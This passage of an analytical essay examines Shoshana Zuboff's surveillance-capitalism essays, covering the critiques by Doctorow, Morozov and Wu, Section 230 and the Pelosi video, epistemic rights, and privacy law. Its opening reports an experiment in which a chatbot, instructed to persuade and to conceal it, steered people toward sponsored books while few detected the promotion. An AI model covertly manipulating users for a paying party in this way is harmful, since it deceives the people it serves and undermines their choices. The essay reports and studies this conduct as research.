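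| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

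Detection accuracy is the average share of the books people identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The chatbot was a third less successful when it hid its purpose, but it still got far more people to choose sponsored books than the search engine did, and hardly anyone detected the promotion. This is the clearest demonstration of Zuboff's fear that a company can steer a purchase without the buyer noticing.

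The stakes were low, though. When offered a dollar instead of the book, about two thirds of people took the dollar. It's much easier to steer someone who barely cares which book they get than someone choosing a car or a president. The low rate for the search engine is also awkward for Zuboff, because placing products near the top of the results had no clear effect, and that is much closer to the business she was writing about in 2020.

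A persuasive machine also doesn't need to know much about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI changed minds more than champion debaters did and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. They trace the advantage mainly to how much information the AI could produce. When they held it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. So the advantage came from knowing more about the subject and writing more about it, not from the knowledge about people that worries Zuboff. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, would use "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and "manipulation" only for deceiving them.

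Hiding the intent to persuade may still help. Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference in the book experiment, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of British political issues, reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. An advertiser might therefore do best to argue openly without revealing who is paying.

### Doctorow's objection

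The writer and activist Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff believes too much of what the companies say about their own powers. In a Boing Boing summary of his 2020 book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, he rejects the idea that Big Tech built "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners" and that Cambridge Analytica then hijacked it. He thinks the real problem is monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they look nowhere else. Apple alone decides which apps run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government got privacy apps removed by ordering Apple to do it, without having to persuade users of anything. Doctorow wants antitrust law enforced across the whole economy.

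The evidence on persuasion mostly favors Doctorow. None of Zuboff's six examples shows anything like mind control, and the effects were very small in the two that had control groups.

Zuboff could reply that she doesn't need one. A company that can bring four more people in a thousand to the polls, and choose which thousand, has a power that no voter gave it. Her list of instrumentarian methods also includes default settings, which can steer people without changing their minds. Defaults work best when users have no alternative, so monopoly and steering reinforce each other. Breaking up the companies also wouldn't by itself stop the tracking. Flo was not a monopoly, and ten smaller Facebooks competing for advertisers might collect just as much data. The security expert Schneier (2020) takes a middle position in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, where he treats surveillance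 and monopoly as both serious problems.

She could add that outsiders see little of the evidence. We know the results of the voting and emotion experiments because Facebook's researchers chose to publish them, and companies have little reason to publish tests that would embarrass them. She would be right that companies hold the data, but unpublished tests could just as easily have shown no effect as shown control. Her reply is convincing only as a claim about modest influence over very large numbers of people, which is much less than "remotely controlled".

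## How was the essay received, and what did the 2021 essay change?

The Times invited letters in response to Zuboff's essay, but the essay seems to have drawn few published replies. It has circulated mainly as reading material. The Social Science Research Council, an American organization, lists it in an online research library, and a computer science course at Wellesley College has a copy on its website.

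Most of Zuboff's critics, including Doctorow, were responding to her 2019 book. A reviewer of the book for FEE, a free-market think tank, complained that she has "barely a single kind word" for companies that have created enormous economic value, but agreed that she had identified three genuine issues, including the commercialization of life online. Evgeny Morozov and Tim Wu, her two most useful critics, also wrote about the book, so their objections apply to the essay only where it makes the same claims.

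### Morozov's simpler explanation

Morozov (2019), who writes about technology and politics, reviewed Zuboff's book at great length in The Baffler, a left-wing magazine, almost a year before the essay appeared. *Capitalism's New Clothes* began by calling her earlier newspaper articles "remarkably prescient", then separated two claims that Morozov thought she ran together. The modest claim is that Google and Facebook collect data in ways that harm their users' autonomy, and the ambitious one is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, so that companies must now put its demand for data first.

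Morozov thinks the modest claim hardly needs 700 pages and that Zuboff asserts the ambitious one without proving it. He says she reasons in a circle when she lacks evidence, claiming that companies act like surveillance capitalists because surveillance capitalism requires it. He argues instead that technology companies want long-term profits, like all companies, so they try to outgrow their rivals, push costs onto others and use their political influence, and they collect data where it helps. Investors kept funding Uber while it lost billions of dollars a year, which makes much more sense if they were betting that it would outlast its competitors than if they were mainly buying data.

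Zuboff could accept most of Morozov's argument that profit drives these companies. The surveillance dividend is a kind of profit, and she wants to ban human futures markets because she expects companies to collect less data once it is no longer profitable. Profit is also too general an explanation to guide lawmakers, since it applies equally well to any business. But Morozov's explanation is better for predicting when companies will change their business. He pointed out that they could move from targeted ads to cloud computing or artificial intelligence, and much of the industry's growth since then has come from those areas.

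He also noticed that the better capitalism Zuboff hopes for would collect data too, and use it to improve services. Her real complaint is therefore about changing people's behavior, and surveillance matters to her mainly as the means. This is a problem for the idea of behavioral surplus, because the same data can both improve a service and count as surplus. Amazon, for example, uses data from its Kindle e-reader to recommend books that customers may like and to show them ads, so somebody has to decide which uses to allow.

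Morozov also objects that Zuboff sees only individual consumers, who can't make collective demands except for better things to buy. This objection is much weaker against the essay than against the book. In the essay, she calls privacy a collective good, compares the action she wants with the fight for trade unions, and asks lawmakers to ally with badly paid workers. But she doesn't explain what the new organizations would bargain for.

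Morozov's least convincing claim is his conclusion that resistance "will not win" until people understand surveillance capitalism as part of capitalism in general (quoted in Holmes, 2019, *James Bridle*, a mailing-list post about another review of the book). California outlawed the secret recording of phone calls without settling how surveillance relates to capitalism, and a jury applied that law to Meta almost 60 years later.

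### Wu's comparison with older advertising

Wu, a Columbia law professor known for his work on antitrust, reviewed Zuboff's book in *Bigger Brother*, published in the New York Review of Books in April 2020. Wu (2020) thinks Zuboff's great achievement was to connect surveillance with power, which makes older complaints about "creepiness" look quaint. But he finds the book overwrought and says its portrait of Google "risks caricature". He sees Google as a somewhat idealistic company that gave in to ordinary pressure for revenue, and he treats its 2004 share sale as the turning point. He also thinks Zuboff gives Google too much credit, since an engineer at Netscape had already invented the cookie, the web's first important surveillance tool.

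Wu argues that surveillance grew because watching people became more profitable than building walls. For about four centuries, walls had been more profitable because people paid for houses with separate bedrooms, so capitalism protected privacy more or less by accident. Wu's explanation is closer to Morozov's than to Zuboff's, because the profit motive stays the same and only what is profitable changes.

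Wu then asks whether Google and Facebook really influence people more than older advertisers and propagandists did. The Marlboro Man, introduced in 1954, was credited with a 3,000 percent increase in sales of a cigarette once marketed to women. Neither that figure nor Zuboff's 3,590 percent proves causation. Wu's question is still a good one, and the small effects in Facebook's experiments suggest that the answer is often no. He suspects that much of social media's political power comes from old techniques such as false information, scapegoating and endless repetition. Data helps propagandists find the right audience, but he doubts that this amounts to a new form of power.

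A partial answer to Wu is that targeted advertising is less accountable than mass advertising, even if it is no more persuasive. Everyone could see the Marlboro Man, including doctors and members of Congress, which banned cigarette ads from television and radio in 1970. An ad that appears on one person's phone is much harder for anyone else to criticize.

Wu thinks Zuboff is at her best on what happens when governments use the same tools. His example is China's social credit system, under which officials had barred 26.82 million people from buying plane tickets by 2019 for "untrustworthy" conduct. But a ticket ban is an old-fashioned punishment that works because the person knows about it, whereas Zuboff's instrumentarian power works best when nobody notices it.

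### Section 230 and the Pelosi video

Zuboff blames some of the platforms' behavior on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what others post on it. She says Congress thereby "cemented" the delusion that platforms are mere bulletin boards, and that the law let Mark Zuckerberg refuse to remove a faked video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House.

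The history is nearly the reverse. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a libelous post because it moderated its bulletin boards. Four years earlier, a service that left its content alone had escaped liability. Congress expected companies to edit, and it wrote Section 230 partly so that they could remove offensive posts without taking on a publisher's liability. Zuboff is right, however, that the law also protects companies that choose to leave posts up.

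The video, from May 2019, was a recording of Pelosi that was slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Facebook left it up, showed it to fewer people and added links to fact-checks, while YouTube took it down. Both decisions were legal, and Section 230 is only part of the reason. No law required Facebook to remove the video, and the First Amendment would make such a law hard to write, because a false statement about a politician doesn't lose its protection just by being false. The Supreme Court also recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms exercise their own free speech rights when they choose what to show in their feeds.

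Defamation is the main exception. Pelosi could have sued whoever made the video if she could show that it falsely portrayed her as drunk and that its maker knew this was false. Section 230 prevented her from suing Facebook for defamation. Without it, she would have had an unusually good argument, because Facebook's fact-checking partners had already told the company that the video was misleading. She might still have lost if a court had regarded the video as satire. Repealing Section 230 would have allowed her to sue, but it would not have created a duty to take the video down.

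Zuboff's other example is Facebook's decision not to fact-check political ads. The comparison with traditional media weakens this example, because television stations had less freedom than Facebook to reject a candidate's lies. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' ads, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that candidates' opponents can't sue a station for libel over those ads.

She also says Section 230 gave Cambridge Analytica its opportunity. That may be true of the messages the firm spread, but the law doesn't excuse a company's careless handling of data. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 after the scandal prompted an investigation.

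### "Caveat Usor"

Zuboff published a longer academic version of the argument in 2020 as a book chapter, "Caveat Usor" ("let the user beware"). Whole passages match the essay, including those on Facebook's experiments and Pokémon Go, and the chapter again gives the wrong starting year for the 3,590 percent figure. Unlike the essay, though, it gives epistemic rights a proper foundation.

Zuboff borrows this idea from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that societies write a right into law only when something threatens it. Nobody has declared a right to breathe, because nobody has systematically interfered with breathing. She thinks that for most of history people likewise had the right to decide who knew about their lives without needing a law, but that they need one now.

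Zuboff's model is the European "right to be forgotten". In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled for Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who objected that searches for his name still brought up an old notice about the foreclosure of his home. Google's Eric Schmidt described a collision between the right to be forgotten and the right to know. Zuboff replies that the court was redistributing the right to know from Google to the individual. That doesn't describe what changed, because Google stopped showing the link in searches for his name, which made it harder for the public to learn about the foreclosure, while Google could still know about it. Google also makes the first decision on each new removal request, although people can appeal to regulators and courts.

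The chapter also makes a bolder argument about economic freedom. Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek defended free markets partly by arguing that nobody can know enough to direct them. Zuboff says the big platforms can now see the whole market, so they "know too much to qualify for freedom". Here she takes the companies' boasts at face value. Knowing what billions of people click on is very different from knowing what they need or what it would cost to supply it.

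Zuboff is more persuasive about data ownership. She compares it to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory instead of asking whether the child should work there at all. Owning their data also wouldn't help users much, because even if they owned every photo they had posted, they still wouldn't own the predictions a company had made from those photos.

### From steering to chaos

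Zuboff returned to the Times on 29 January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, with an essay reprinted as TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* (2021). The metaphor in its title was not new. She had defined surveillance capitalism in the book as "a coup from above", and in the 2020 essay she wrote of a "bloodless coup from above". Now she called it an "epistemic coup", an unelected takeover by companies of the authority to decide who knows what, and divided it into four stages:

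1. Companies claim people's lives as raw material for data.
2. Epistemic inequality rises sharply.
3. Algorithms spread corrupt information for profit, causing "epistemic chaos".
4. Private computer systems override democratic government.

The words "epistemic inequality" link back to the 2020 essay, where Zuboff defined the term as unequal access to learning imposed by commercial mechanisms. In 2021 she defines it more simply, as the gap between how much a person is able to learn and how much others are able to learn about that person. The new definition is easier to understand, but it leaves out the commercial cause, so it would also cover a hospital or tax office that knows things about people that they don't know themselves.

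In the 2021 essay, Zuboff kept the three questions about who knows and who decides but dropped instrumentarian power and economies of action. In 2020 she described companies steering people toward chosen outcomes, while in 2021 she says they don't care what people engage with as long as people keep engaging. She writes that asking such a company to reject content is like asking a coal mine to throw out coal for being dirty. She no longer has to prove that anyone can control a shopper, but she now has to prove that the platforms' indifference causes the chaos.

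Zuboff's best evidence is a Facebook researcher's finding that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups. That figure doesn't show how many people would have found the groups anyway, but Facebook was clearly making it easier. The pandemic figures are weaker. In early 2020, Facebook posts linking to 34 far-right websites drew 80 million interactions, over six times as many as posts linking to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined. But as Zuboff reports it, this count covers all links to those sites, and some may have had nothing to do with Covid. She also cites an estimate that at least 130,000 American deaths could have been avoided, partly through a mask mandate. Governments decide on mask mandates, so it's unfair to attribute those deaths to "lethal strategies of epistemic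 chaos for profit".

Her account of the Capitol attack has a similar problem. She says that Facebook blocked Donald Trump on 7 January, the day after it became clear that Democrats would control the Senate, and takes this as a sign that the company was adapting to new rulers. But 7 January was also the day after the attack, so the timing fits a response to the attack equally well.

The main objection to the third stage, found in Wu's review from nine months earlier, is that false stories also spread through television, talk radio and private messages, none of which requires a profile of each person. The fourth stage is a forecast, and the judgments against Meta suggest that courts still have some power over these companies.

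The Markup, a news site that covered technology companies, cited the 2021 essay in an interview with Zuboff about Facebook's business. Zuboff's *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (2022) reworked the four stages into an academic theory and brought back the idea of remotely steering behavior, with Trump's 2016 campaign as an example.

### The remedies side by side

| | January 2020 | January 2021 |
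|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A legal right for individuals to choose whether their experience becomes data | Epistemic rights, and laws to end commercial surveillance at the point of collection |
| Using data | No separate rule | Use must serve the genuine needs of people and communities |
| Making money from data | A ban on human futures markets | A ban on commercial practices that create demand for data |
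| Antitrust | Vital but not enough | Useful, but break-ups would leave surveillance in place |
| Collective action | New legal protections, modeled on union rights | Union rights appear as a precedent, with no new proposal |

Zuboff already thought in 2020 that antitrust was not enough, and in 2021 she explained why. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but its 34 successors kept selling oil, and she thinks splitting up Facebook would change as little. The comparison is good, but she had also argued in 2020 that people use these services because they lack comparable alternatives. If so, more competition should help at least some of them.

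The bigger change is that the 2021 proposal would stop "massive-scale extraction" whether or not people agreed to it. Under the 2020 proposal, the 98 percent of Delta passengers who accepted a face scan could go on accepting it. The 2021 version deals better with Zuboff's point that one person's choice affects others, but she doesn't say how much collection is too much. Wu's proposal is more precise. It would let companies collect only the data a task requires and make them delete or anonymize it afterwards. A cocktail app, for example, could store recipes but not its users' locations. This is close to a ban on behavioral surplus, and it is easier to apply because a judge can ask what data an app needs.

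In *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation*, Zuboff (2021) adds that limits on extraction don't threaten free expression because they treat all content alike. American courts may disagree. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, largely because it singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. Zuboff's earlier proposal to ban human futures markets could fail for the same reason. Her later proposal to limit extraction would be legally safer if it restricted data collection for every purpose.

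Zuboff also complains in the 2021 essay that Apple and Google refused to adapt their phones to governments' contact-tracing apps during the pandemic. The example is awkward because the companies were resisting apps that would have collected information about people's contacts in central databases. She evidently cares more about who made the decision than about how much data it protected.

European law has moved further toward these remedies than American law. Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has barred platforms from targeting ads with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, and from showing children ads based on profiling. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. The European Commission also fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users choose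 between paying and accepting fully personalized ads, though that November it proposed loosening parts of the EU's data protection law. In the United States, Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither, and states have acted first. Illinois has required written consent for face scans since 2008 and forbids companies to sell them, which covers much of what Zuboff wants for facial data. Five days after her 2020 essay appeared, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, later raised to $650 million, to settle a lawsuit under that law. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2025 comes closest to Wu's rule, limiting companies to the data they reasonably need to provide what a customer asked for. None of these laws bans the sale of predictions about adults.
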